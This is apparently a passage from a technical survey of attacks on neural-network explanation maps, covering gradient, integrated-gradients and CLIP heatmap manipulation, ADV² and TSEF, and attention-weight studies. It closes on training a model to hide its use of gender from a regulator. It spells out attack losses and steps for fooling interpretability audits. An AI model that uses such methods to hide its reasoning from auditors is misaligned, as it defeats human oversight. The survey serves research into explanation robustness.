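$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

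A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map is the same for every input and nobody can attack it. The simplest model with a gradient that does move puts a weighted sum through one curved function, $S = g(w \cdot x)$. The relative change in each feature's score is then

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

The attacker wants to make $w \cdot \delta$ large without changing any input value by more than $\epsilon$. The best choice is to change every value by the full $\epsilon$, with the same sign as its weight, so $\delta_i = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The contributions then all have the same sign and add up to $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

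This sum grows with the number of input values, $d$. Ghorbani and colleagues treat the length of the weight vector as fixed, since training normally discourages large weights. If the length is 1 and the $d$ weights are equal in size, each has size $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the sum is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a colour image 32 pixels on a side and about 388 for one 224 pixels on a side. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their typical effect stays near $\epsilon$ however large the image is. So in this model, a planned change has about $\sqrt{d}$ times the effect of noise.

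Ghorbani and colleagues found maps for small CIFAR-10 pictures harder to change than maps for ImageNet photographs, as we would expect from the argument. This is weak evidence, though, because they used a different network for each set of images, and the networks may differ in fragility for other reasons.

A more basic flaw in the one-unit model as an explanation of these attacks is that every feature's score changes by the same fraction. The map therefore would not change at all after the scaling that Ghorbani and colleagues apply, which makes each map add up to one. The input change that alters the gradient most also alters the prediction most, but the attacker wants to keep the prediction unchanged.

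A model with several units removes both difficulties, because the units' contributions to the gradient can change by different fractions. Ghorbani and colleagues work through a two-layer network, $S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x)$, whose weight vectors $w_j$ are all at right angles. The change in the gradient is

$$H\delta = \sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j \cdot x)\,(w_j \cdot \delta)\, w_j$$

For an input change $\delta$ of fixed length, the gradient moves most when $\delta$ points along the weight vector $w_j$ with the largest $|v_j\, g''(w_j \cdot x)|\,\lVert w_j \rVert^2$, whereas the score moves most when $\delta$ points along the gradient, which is a weighted sum of all the weight vectors. These directions generally differ, so an attacker can use the permitted change to move the map while leaving the score mostly unchanged.

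To test this in a trained network, they computed the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They retrained their network with softplus for this test because the ReLU version has no usable Hessian. They conclude that fragility of the map can be orthogonal to fragility of the prediction. The max model behaves the same way once it is smooth enough. At $\beta = 1$, its output rises fastest when $x_1$ and $x_2$ increase together, and its gradient changes fastest when one rises as the other falls.

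### Curvature and distance along the surface

Dombrowski and colleagues consider the surface formed by all inputs for which the winning class has the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. An attacker who keeps the output constant moves along the surface, so the map can change direction only if the surface bends.

For the max model with output 1.00, the "surface" is an L-shaped line with its corner at (1.00, 1.00). The route along it from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) goes up to the corner and then left, a distance of 0.020, whereas the straight-line distance is 0.014. The perpendicular keeps the same direction along each arm of the L and turns through a right angle at the corner, where the curvature is infinite.

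Their Theorem 1 makes this precise for networks with softplus in place of ReLU. Let $h$ be the gradient divided by its own length, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs with the same output. Then

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $d_g$ is the shortest distance between the inputs along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, the fastest rate at which the perpendicular turns per unit of distance. $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem requires the nearby part of the surface to be connected and the gradient's length to stay above some positive minimum.

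The proof first bounds the Hessian by $\beta$ times a constant computed from the sizes of the weights in every layer. Dividing by the minimum length of the gradient gives a bound on the curvature. Adding up this bound along the shortest route then gives a limit on the total change in the map.

In the smoothed max model with $\beta = 100$, the sharp corner becomes a tight bend with a maximum curvature of 70.7, and the distance along the curve between the two inputs is 0.0147. The map can change by at most the product of these two numbers, 1.04, and it actually changes by 0.84. With $\beta = 1$, the maximum curvature is 0.71, and both the limit and the actual change are about 0.01.

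Dombrowski and colleagues conclude from the theorem that two images can have very different maps if they are close enough in a straight line to look identical but lie far apart along a strongly curved surface. They also argue for smoothing as a defence, because the limit shrinks in proportion to $\beta$.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the change in the map, so an attacker may not be able to achieve a large change even when the limit is large. The constant is a product of weight sizes across all the layers and may be enormous for a deep network. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar layer-by-layer product and warn that such bounds are rarely tight. The theorem also requires exactly equal outputs, but real attacks keep them only approximately equal, and it covers only the simple gradient.

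For integrated gradients, Lundstrom and colleagues supply a comparable limit. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, no derivative for input value $i$ exceeds $M$ in size, and that value can vary over a range $r_i$. Then its integrated-gradients score changes by at most

$$M + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_i L$$

per unit of distance that the input moves. The factor of one half appears because the reference input stays still. A point halfway along the path moves only half as far as the input does, and the average over the whole path is also a half. In the smoothed max model with $\beta = 100$, reference (0, 0) and inputs between 0 and 1, this allows the score of $x_1$ to change by 0.37. The actual change is 0.24, from 0.62 to 0.38.

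This reasoning does not extend to attention maps. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that the curvature of the output with respect to the input does not determine how easily those maps change.

### Is the network at fault, or the method?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the problem to the network and write that even after an attack, the map is "doing what it is supposed to do". Myana and colleagues also attribute it to the network, whose gradients they describe as irregular. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs and puts no direct limit on how much the gradient may vary from one input to the next.

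Mehrpanah and colleagues add evidence that the network itself affects how stable gradient maps are. They show, under idealised assumptions about late training, that a larger learning rate lowers the network's curvature with respect to the input. Their experiments link larger learning rates to more stable gradient maps. If the same explanation method gives steadier maps on a network of the same design trained differently, the method can't be the only cause of the instability.

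A gradient can be a poor explanation even without an attack. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) describes a function that depends on only one of two features, $a$ or $b$, at a time, and the gap between them determines which. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so $b$ gets no credit, yet raising $b$ to 15.9 lifts the output to 18. At the nearby input (20, 12.1), the gradient is (0, 1). Both the instability and the misleading score arise here because the gradient describes such a small neighbourhood that it misses what the function does over any distance a user would care about.

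The max model supports the same conclusion. Its simple gradient map flips when a small change reverses which of its two inputs is larger, yet the model is hard to call fragile, because its output never moves by more than the largest change in its inputs. Taking the larger of two numbers is also a sensible thing for a model to do. If the numbers were suspicion scores for two regions of a scan, many doctors would want the higher one.

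SHAP scores barely change for the same model. With (0, 0) as the baseline, $x_1$ contributes 1.00 if it is added first and 0.01 if it is added second, for an average of 0.505, and $x_2$ scores 0.495. At (0.99, 1.00) the two scores swap, so each changes by only 0.01. The function alone therefore did not force the gradient map to flip. This doesn't make SHAP safe on real networks, where *SAFARI* also attacked it.

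Blaming only the network or only the explanation method therefore seems wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues call the network's curvature "one important culprit", but the remedy they test leaves the network as it is and changes how the map is calculated. Myana and colleagues do the same. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed until someone states the assumptions behind each. On that view, Ghorbani and colleagues are right about what a gradient measures, but a gradient may still be the wrong thing to show a user.

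A gradient map is often inadequate for a user who needs a stable reason, such as a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy. In the max model, either feature would be nearly enough by itself at both inputs, but the gradient map assigns all the importance to one of them.

A stable explanation can also fail to show how much the output depends on a single input. A model that averages $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets SHAP scores of 0.500 and 0.495 at (1.00, 0.99), almost the same as the max model's. But setting $x_1$ to zero roughly halves the average, while it lowers the maximum by only 0.01. A user who took the similar maps to mean that the two models work the same way would badly misjudge what happens when one piece of evidence turns out to be false.

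How much this instability matters depends on what the map is used for. An engineer checking a network for sharp variation can treat two conflicting maps as a useful finding. But a doctor deciding where to insert a needle has to choose one place, and a high score on a single gradient map is weak grounds for choosing a region unless that region also scores highly on other inputs the doctor would consider the same scan.

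## Changing gradient maps with full access

An attacker who has a network's weights can replace ReLU with softplus and calculate how changing each pixel would change the explanation map. They still have to decide how the map should change and how to keep the image and the prediction close to the originals. Ghorbani and colleagues made the map as different as they could from the original within a strict limit on every pixel, while Dombrowski and colleagues made it resemble a map they had chosen in advance. The networks they attacked are long out of date, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but attacks published in 2026 still use the same steps.

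### Pushing the map away from the original

The attack of Ghorbani and colleagues needs a number $D$ that grows as the map moves in the direction the attacker wants. It then works like this:

1. Calculate the derivative of $D$ with respect to every input value.
2. Move every input value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original.
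4. Repeat $P$ times. Of all the images produced along the way, keep the one with the largest $D$ that still gets the original label.

In symbols, the first three steps are

$$x^{(p)} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\Big(x^{(p-1)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x^{(p-1)})\big)\Big)$$

$D$ has three versions. The examples in the table use the five-pixel map from earlier, with its pixels in a row. Its scores are (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) before the attack and (0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05) after it.

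| Version | What $D$ measures | Change in $D$ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ | Minus the total score of the $k$ pixels that scored highest at the start | −0.70 to −0.40, with $k = 2$ |
| Mass-centre | Distance between the old and new centres of the map, weighting each pixel's position by its score | 0 to 0.65 pixels |
| Targeted | Total score inside a region the attacker chose | 0.15 to 0.40, for the third pixel |

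The scores always add up to one, so any score that the top-$k$ attack removes from the leading pixels must go to other pixels. Only the targeted version of the attack lets the attacker choose which ones.

The two-input max model illustrates the steps. Suppose the attacker starts at (1.00, 0.99), wants to move the score to $x_2$, and searches on the smoothed model with $\beta = 100$, a step of 0.005 and a limit of 0.01. At the start, $x_2$ has a score of 0.27. The derivatives show that lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ will increase this score, so the first step leads to (0.995, 0.995), where the score is 0.50, and the second to (0.99, 1.00), where it is 0.73. A third step would exceed the limit, so clipping returns the input to (0.99, 1.00). On the real ReLU model, the map has changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

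$D$ has no term for the prediction, so the search can reach images with a different label. Only the selection rule in step 4 removes them. This was enough in the experiments, where no label changed.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the attack against simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, using 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They used 300 steps of size 0.5. A pixel that always moves the same way reaches a limit of 8 after 16 steps, so the remaining steps mostly change which pixels go up and which go down. With their settings, each integrated-gradients map takes 100 gradients, and the attack differentiates through all of them at every step, for a total of 30,000 gradients per image. An attacker with the weights can do all this on their own computer, and the hospital or factory receives only the finished image.

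Random noise can change an explanation map without any knowledge of the model. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. When pixels can change by up to 8, a drop in overlap to 30% is therefore not evidence that a planned attack succeeded, and such an attack can lower the overlap by at most another 30 percentage points.

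The planned attacks changed the maps much more than noise did, by both overlap and rank correlation. The difference was clearer in how far the centre of the map moved. Noise rearranged small pockets of the map but left its overall shape roughly intact, while the mass-centre attack moved the bright area to another part of the picture. The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks looked about equally strong by overlap and rank correlation, but the mass-centre attack changed the maps more visibly, which suggests that top-$k$ overlap misses something viewers care about.

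Integrated gradients were the most robust method on every measure, both on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, where the network was right 73% of the time, but they could still be manipulated. In the example of a targeted attack, a network correctly recognises a trailer truck, and a change of at most 8 per pixel shifts the focus of all three kinds of map to a cloud above it. The researchers give no average for targeted attacks because each image needs its own target region, so the evidence for these attacks is limited to a handful of pictures.

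### Copying a chosen map

A cloud is a fairly loose target. Dombrowski and colleagues wanted the altered image to reproduce a complete map, pixel by pixel, and to leave all the class probabilities nearly unchanged. They put both aims into one loss and lowered it by gradient descent on the image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x+\delta) - h_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

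The constant $\gamma$ sets how heavily the loss weights a change in the output relative to a mismatch in the map. After each step, the attack resets any pixel value outside the valid range for an image. AttaXAI, the trial-and-error attack described earlier, later used nearly the same loss without using the model's gradients.

In most of their experiments they multiplied the map term by $10^{11}$ and the output term by $10^6$. The weights are so large because the squared errors are very small. In an image 224 pixels on a side, a typical pixel has a score of about 0.00002, and the square of an error that size is about $4 \times 10^{-10}$.

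Here the output term discourages changes in the prediction at every step of the search, whereas the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues has no such term. But the loss doesn't penalize the size of $\delta$, and the procedure sets no limit on it like $\epsilon$.

They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, a large convolutional network: simple gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from training data before propagating backwards. For each method they ran 100 trials, each time drawing two ImageNet photographs at random, using the map of one as the target and altering the other to reproduce that map. In the best-known example, the map of a dog photograph takes on the outline of a cat. In another, the target is a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated",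 which shows that the target need not resemble a real explanation.

For all six methods, the new maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered images closely resembled the originals. No image changed class, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was around $10^{-3}$. Dombrowski and colleagues don't set a threshold for success, so they report a distribution of similarity scores rather than a success rate.

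The evidence is more limited for networks other than VGG-16. Dombrowski and colleagues found comparable results on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, but only for the simple gradient, and they needed up to 4,000 steps instead of 1,500. On CIFAR-10, they attacked LRP and showed two examples.

These results don't conflict with the earlier experiments, although integrated gradients seem more vulnerable here, since 500 steps were enough to copy a whole map, a third of the number for the simple gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues ranked the methods under the same strict limit on every pixel, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues set no such limit and used a larger learning rate for integrated gradients. The networks and reference inputs also differed. Averaging along a path makes the map harder to alter with a given amount of change to the image, but an attacker who can change the image somewhat more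 can still alter the map.

### What the attackers knew

Each group acted as both attacker and user. They used the same settings to compute the map they attacked and the map they tested, so the attacker knew everything that could affect the tested map.

| Item | Ghorbani and colleagues | Dombrowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All, for SqueezeNet and a CIFAR-10 network | All, for VGG-16 and the other networks |
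| Explanation method | Known, with a separate attack for each | Known, with a separate attack for each |
| Reference input for integrated gradients | Average colour on ImageNet, average image on CIFAR-10 | All zeros |
| Points on the path | 100 | 30 |
| Scaling of the map | Known | Known |
| Original image | Known | Known |

The settings don't all matter equally. Dombrowski and colleagues checked that 30 points were enough for the scores to add up approximately to the model's output. If sums with 30 and 100 points are both close to the true integral, an attack should work almost as well when the attacker guesses the wrong number.

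An attack could fail if the attacker holds the weights but guesses the reference input wrongly, because the reference input determines where the whole path runs. In the max model, the change that reverses the map when the path starts at (0, 0) barely affects it when the path starts at (0, 0.5). Real networks have far more kinks than this toy model, so a wrong guess could weaken the attack less or more than it does here, and neither group's experiments measure this effect. The attacker could also design one image to work for several likely reference inputs, but that takes more computation and probably a larger change to the image.

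### The same idea on a vision-language model

Babadi and Karimipour's X-Shift attack extends this approach to CLIP. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into two equally long lists of numbers, or vectors, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. It classifies an image by picking the best match among texts such as "bench" and "wall". It also produces a vector for each patch of the image. X-Shift attacks heatmaps that show how well each patch matches a given text.

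These maps show patch scores that come directly from the forward pass, not gradients. An attacker therefore needs only first derivatives to change them, so ReLU's missing second derivative is not a problem. The attacker needs the weights, the text whose heatmap the user will see, and the texts that define the classes. The maps don't use a reference input, so the attacker doesn't have to guess one.

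The attack combines four aims in one loss:

- Raise the match between the best-matching patches and a target text, such as "ground", and lower it for the remaining patches.
- Keep the original class as the best match for the whole image.
- Make every patch match the target text better than any other text, by a set margin.
- Concentrate the heatmap in a few patches.

After each step, the attacker keeps only the largest pixel changes. In one example, CLIP still recognises a bench, but the heatmap highlights an unrelated part of the scene.

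The published method needs some corrections before anyone could reproduce the results. The algorithm adds the sign of the gradient to the image, which would raise a loss the attacker wants to lower. Minimising the fourth term as described spreads the heatmap out instead of concentrating it. These errors may be in the write-up and not in the code that produced the results.

Babadi and Karimipour measure success by intersection over union, which is the number of patches in the top group both before and after the attack, divided by the number in it at either time. Lower values mean a bigger change. Across three versions of CLIP, the averages were 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. If the two groups are the same size, about 62% of the top patches stayed in the group at 0.45, and about 93% at 0.87. The attack therefore changed a good part of the heatmap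 on ImageNet and very little on Flickr30k.

The evidence for X-Shift is weaker than the pictures suggest. The attacks it is compared with all target the prediction and can change a pixel by up to 128 on the 0 to 255 scale, while X-Shift can change it by at most 4. The comparison doesn't include random noise of the same size as X-Shift's changes, so a reader can't tell how much of the shift in the explanation came from choosing those changes deliberately.

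The check on the prediction also does not guarantee that the label stayed the same on ImageNet, where the largest change in any class probability was 0.004 or less. In the comparison on MS-COCO, one of the ordinary attacks flipped CLIP's prediction while changing no probability by more than 0.0014. A change that small can be enough to alter the top class when CLIP's probabilities are this close together. Babadi and Karimipour do report directly that X-Shift kept the label in the two cases in that comparison.

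In the test of the separate loss terms, the intersection over union was 0.79 with all the terms, 0.82 with only the heatmap term, and 0.72 with only the prediction and margin terms. By the paper's own measure, a lower value means a bigger change, so the map changed most when the attack left out the term meant to change it. The results are interpreted in the paper as though the opposite were true, with a higher value meaning a bigger change. The margin term also pulls patches towards the target text, which may explain the result, but the test doesn't support the claim that every term is necessary.

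Babadi and Karimipour also test images prepared to attack the patch scores on other heatmaps, including a gradient-based one. The maps change in their example pictures, but they don't measure the change, and they warn that these methods produce diffuse maps on CLIP even for clean images. X-Shift is good evidence that patch-and-text heatmaps can be changed with full access, but it provides little evidence about gradient maps.

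### Changing the prediction and keeping the map

All the attacks described so far change the explanation without changing the prediction. An attacker may instead want a wrong prediction with an explanation that looks normal. Ordinary adversarial examples often change the map as well as the label, and some researchers have proposed using unusual maps to detect them. Keeping the map normal would help an attack avoid this kind of detection.

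Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built the attack that later work of this kind starts from. ADV², as they call it, lowers the loss

$$\ell\big(g(x+\delta),\, c_{\text{target}}\big) + \lambda\, \lVert h(x+\delta) - h_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

while keeping every pixel within $\epsilon$ of the original. The first term is small when the network is confident in the wrong class, and the target map is usually that of the clean image. The attacker knows the classifier and the explanation method completely.

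To make the search work, the attacker first runs 400 steps of an ordinary attack to get the wrong label, then starts to repair the map. For gradient maps, the attacker also aims for slightly less than complete certainty in the wrong class, because once the network gives that class a probability of 1, the slope of the first term vanishes and the search stalls.

Zhang and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images on each of two networks with four kinds of map: simple gradients; CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM; RTS, which trains a second network to draw the map; and MASK, which searches for the regions that lower the class probability most when replaced with noise. The attack made the network predict the chosen wrong class in 96% to 100% of cases. In attacks on a competition-winning model for skin lesions, the maps also stayed close to the originals, with an intersection over union above 0.62 for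 every method.

The simple gradient map was the hardest to keep intact and was also hard to steer. When the target was a random patch, the CAM maps ended up at an average distance of 0.04 from the target and 0.50 from the original. For gradient maps the distances were 0.10 and 0.16, so the attack moved them only part of the way toward the target. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient maps are hard to keep intact because the attacker follows the gradient to change the prediction, and has difficulty doing so without also changing the gradient.

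For integrated gradients they try to prove that such a conflict exists. Their proof uses the original image as a stand-in for the reference input, but a similar result follows directly from completeness. If $F$ is the same output before and after the attack, and the reference input stays fixed, the scores must change in total by at least as much as the output does:

$$\sum_i \big|h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x)\big| \;\ge\; \big|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\big|$$

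Raising the probability of "malignant" from 0.05 to 0.95 must therefore change the scores for "malignant" by at least 0.90 in total. Spread over the 50,176 pixels of a standard image, that is about 0.00002 per pixel, which no viewer would see. The limit also disappears if the software shows the map for whichever class the model predicts, because the maps before and after the attack then explain different outputs. Zhang and colleagues accept that the constraint may be too loose to stop an attack. When the attacker keeps the prediction fixed, the required change is zero, so completeness offers no protection against an attacker who redistributes the scores without changing their total.

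ADV² also shows how much an attacker depends on knowing which explanation method is used. An attack that kept the gradient map steady still left the CAM map at a distance of 0.24 from the original, slightly more than the 0.22 after an ordinary attack that ignored explanations.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, bring this kind of attack to signals such as heart recordings. A believable explanation of such a signal usually marks one short stretch, for instance a single abnormal beat. An ordinary attack changes every point slightly, and Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single step of this kind puts a total score of at least

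$$c\,\epsilon\,(d - |\Omega|)$$

outside the stretch $\Omega$ that the attacker wants to highlight. Here $d$ is the number of input values and $c$ is a constant. The longer the signal, the more stray score accumulates. The proof assumes that a fixed share of the points outside the stretch have scores that respond to the step, and this assumption does much of the work.

Their attack, TSEF, avoids the problem by changing only a few connected stretches. It repeats two stages for 100 rounds:

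1. Find where to make changes. The attack blanks out parts of the signal and looks for the stretches whose removal does most to bring both the prediction and the map closer to their targets. Penalties favour masks that are small and unbroken.
2. Find what to change there. The attack breaks the selected stretches into frequencies, multiplies the strength of each by a number between 0 and 2, and reassembles the signal. It scales the result so that no point moves by more than 10% of the signal's range.

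Ten per cent is a generous allowance compared with the limit of 8 in 255, about 3%, in the early image attacks.

The table gives the results for integrated gradients on a transformer classifier. Success is the share of signals that got the chosen wrong label. Alignment is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every point in the desired stretch scores higher on the map than all the others.

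| Data | Ordinary attack (PGD) | ADV², adapted to signals | TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (synthetic) | 84%, alignment 0.191 | 84%, alignment 0.417 | 85%, alignment 0.545 |
| SeqComb-MV (synthetic) | 73%, alignment 0.183 | 73%, alignment 0.281 | 78%, alignment 0.334 |
| PAM (activity sensors) | 59%, alignment 0.646 | 59%, alignment 0.681 | 59%, alignment 0.713 |
| Epilepsy (brain recordings) | 19%, alignment 0.623 | 19%, alignment 0.629 | 19%, alignment 0.663 |

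TSEF gives the best alignment in every row, but the target differs between rows. In the synthetic data, the target is the part of the signal that determines the class. On SeqComb-MV, alignment was 0.174 after random noise and 0.334 after TSEF, so the map matched that part better after the attack than after harmless noise, even though the label was wrong. In the other two rows, the target is the top 10% of the clean map, which is closer to what a real user would compare against. There, an ordinary attack already left the map largely in place, and TSEF's alignment was only 0.04 to 0.07 higher.

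Results were similar on the heart recordings with TimeX++, an explanation method designed for time series. TSEF and the ordinary attack each changed the label in 95% of cases, with alignments of 0.713 and 0.639. Random noise gave an alignment of 0.636. By this measure, the ordinary attack disturbed the map no more than noise did, so anyone who relied on a disturbed map to reveal tampering would also have missed that attack. This is arguably more troubling for a user than TSEF itself, because the attacker didn't need to know that an explanation existed.

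TSEF requires gradients of both the classifier and the explanation method. TimeX and TimeX++ are themselves trained networks, so an attacker targeting them needs two sets of weights. Wang and colleagues tested the attack without the target's weights by preparing signals on a classifier paired with TimeX++ and trying them on a separately trained classifier paired with the older TimeX. On LowVar, these signals changed 67% of labels, compared with 84% for a direct attack. Alignment fell from 0.751 to 0.361, so the map looked more disturbed than it did under random noise, which left alignment at 0.632.

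## Changing attention maps

A transformer computes its attention weights when it makes a prediction, so an attacker can change them by changing the input. The attack needs only first derivatives, as does X-Shift's attack on patch scores, so ReLU's zero second derivative does not prevent it.

A model's attention map can't be worked out from its output scores alone, so an attacker needs the trained weights, access to the map, or a substitute model to work on.

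### An example with two tokens

Suppose the class token attends to two tokens. The query-key products that go into the softmax, called attention logits, are 2 and 1. The attention weights are then

$$\left(\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1},\ \frac{e^1}{e^2 + e^1}\right) = (0.731,\ 0.269)$$

and the map highlights the first token. If an attacker swaps the logits, the weights swap too and the map highlights the second token. With value vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, the head's output changes by

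$$(0.269\,v_1 + 0.731\,v_2) - (0.731\,v_1 + 0.269\,v_2) = 0.462\,(v_2 - v_1)$$

When the two value vectors are equal, reversing the attention map doesn't change the attention output, so the rest of the network receives exactly the same numbers as before. When the vectors are only similar, the output changes only slightly. With single-number values of 3.0 and 3.1, for instance, it goes from 3.027 to 3.073.

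Gradient descent can find this change without any smoothing. The first weight rises with its own logit at a rate of 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, so the gradient is nonzero from the start. It can still be very small if one token already has nearly all the attention. With logits of 10 and 1, it is about 0.0001. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) reports a related difficulty in pretrained vision transformers, where much less gradient flows through the attention weights than through the values. The paper's attack, Attention-Fool, targets the similarity between queries and keys to pull all the queries towards one chosen key.

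Longer inputs leave more room for the weights to move. If the weights of $n$ tokens change by $\Delta w_j$, the head's output stays the same when

$$\sum_j \Delta w_j\, v_j = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \Delta w_j = 0$$

where the second condition keeps the weights adding up to one. With value vectors of length $d_v$, that makes $d_v + 1$ equations for $n$ unknowns, so the weights can move in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions. The common vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens and value vectors of length 64, which leaves at least 132 directions for each row of attention.

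However, an attacker who changes the input can't choose the attention weights freely, because the same change also alters the queries, keys and values. To swap the logits in the two-token example without changing the values, the attacker has to alter a feature of the tokens that affects the keys but not the values. Such features may well exist, because transformers compute keys and values with separate matrices. It would take experiments to find out whether an invisible change to an image can alter these features.

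Researchers have changed attention maps by overwriting the attention weights inside a trained model, by training models to produce misleading attention, and by changing the input. An attacker who controls only the input can't do the first two, so those experiments don't show what such an attacker can achieve.

### Overwriting the attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. One attention layer averages these vectors with weights $\alpha_t$. For a yes-or-no task the output is

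$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\, (\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of trained weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Each word thus contributes a single number, $\theta \cdot h_t$, and any attention weights that give these numbers the same weighted average give the same prediction.

In one experiment they kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output. In another, they used gradient descent to look for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

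$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) = \tfrac12 \sum_t \alpha_t \log\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac12 \sum_t \tilde\alpha_t \log\frac{\tilde\alpha_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \tfrac12(\alpha_t + \tilde\alpha_t)$$

which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. The swap in the two-token example scores 0.11.

For many texts the search came close to 0.69. In one negative film review, the original attention fell on "waste" and the alternative on "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the attention weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, different attention changed the output, and Jain and Wallace suspect this is because a few words are decisive.

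They also found only a modest rank correlation between attention and gradients, about 0.37 on film reviews, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler model that computes each word's vector from that word alone. They attribute the lower correlation to the recurrent layer, which mixes information from the whole text into every $h_t$ before the attention layer assigns weights. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered attention weights in trained text classifiers but reached a milder conclusion, describing attention as a noisy guide to what matters and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

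Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that attention weights cannot be chosen independently of the model, which computes them from the text with parameters learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, so they did not show that any model would produce them. They themselves accept that such weights might be unlikely under the attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a second explanation does not make the first one false. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so the model combines 179 weights into a single score, and alternative weights are bound to exist.

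Their own experiments begin by giving every word equal attention. On two news-sorting tasks, this barely lowered the model's F1 score, which combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. The model doesn't need its attention for these tasks, so altering it there proves little. Attention did matter on the diabetes task, where the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

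They then trained the same model from eight random starting points to get a baseline for how much attention varies by chance, much as random noise provides a baseline for input changes. For patients without diabetes, attention already varied widely between runs, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less impressive.

Next they trained a complete second model to copy the first model's outputs while moving its attention as far away as possible. On film reviews from IMDb, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615. The attention of a model trained only to copy the outputs diverged by 0.043. This is much better evidence than overwritten weights, because a working model computes the misleading attention from the text.

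Finally, they tested whether the attention weights carry useful information by giving different sets of them to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
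| The original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The model trained to diverge | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the original attention helped the simple network much more than the divergent attention did. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights from ordinary training carry real information about which words matter. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that the BiLSTM itself relied on those words, since the model with divergent attention predicted just as well using weights that were nearly useless to the simple network. An auditor who sees only the predictions and one attention map cannot tell which of the two models produced them.

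### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, had a more specific deception in mind. Their attacker is a company that uses gender to sort job applicants and wants a regulator to believe otherwise. During training they add a penalty to the usual loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

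$I$ is the set of words that the model should appear to ignore, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the first token in the two-token example were in $I$, the penalty would be $1.31\lambda$ before the swap and $0.31\lambda$ after it.

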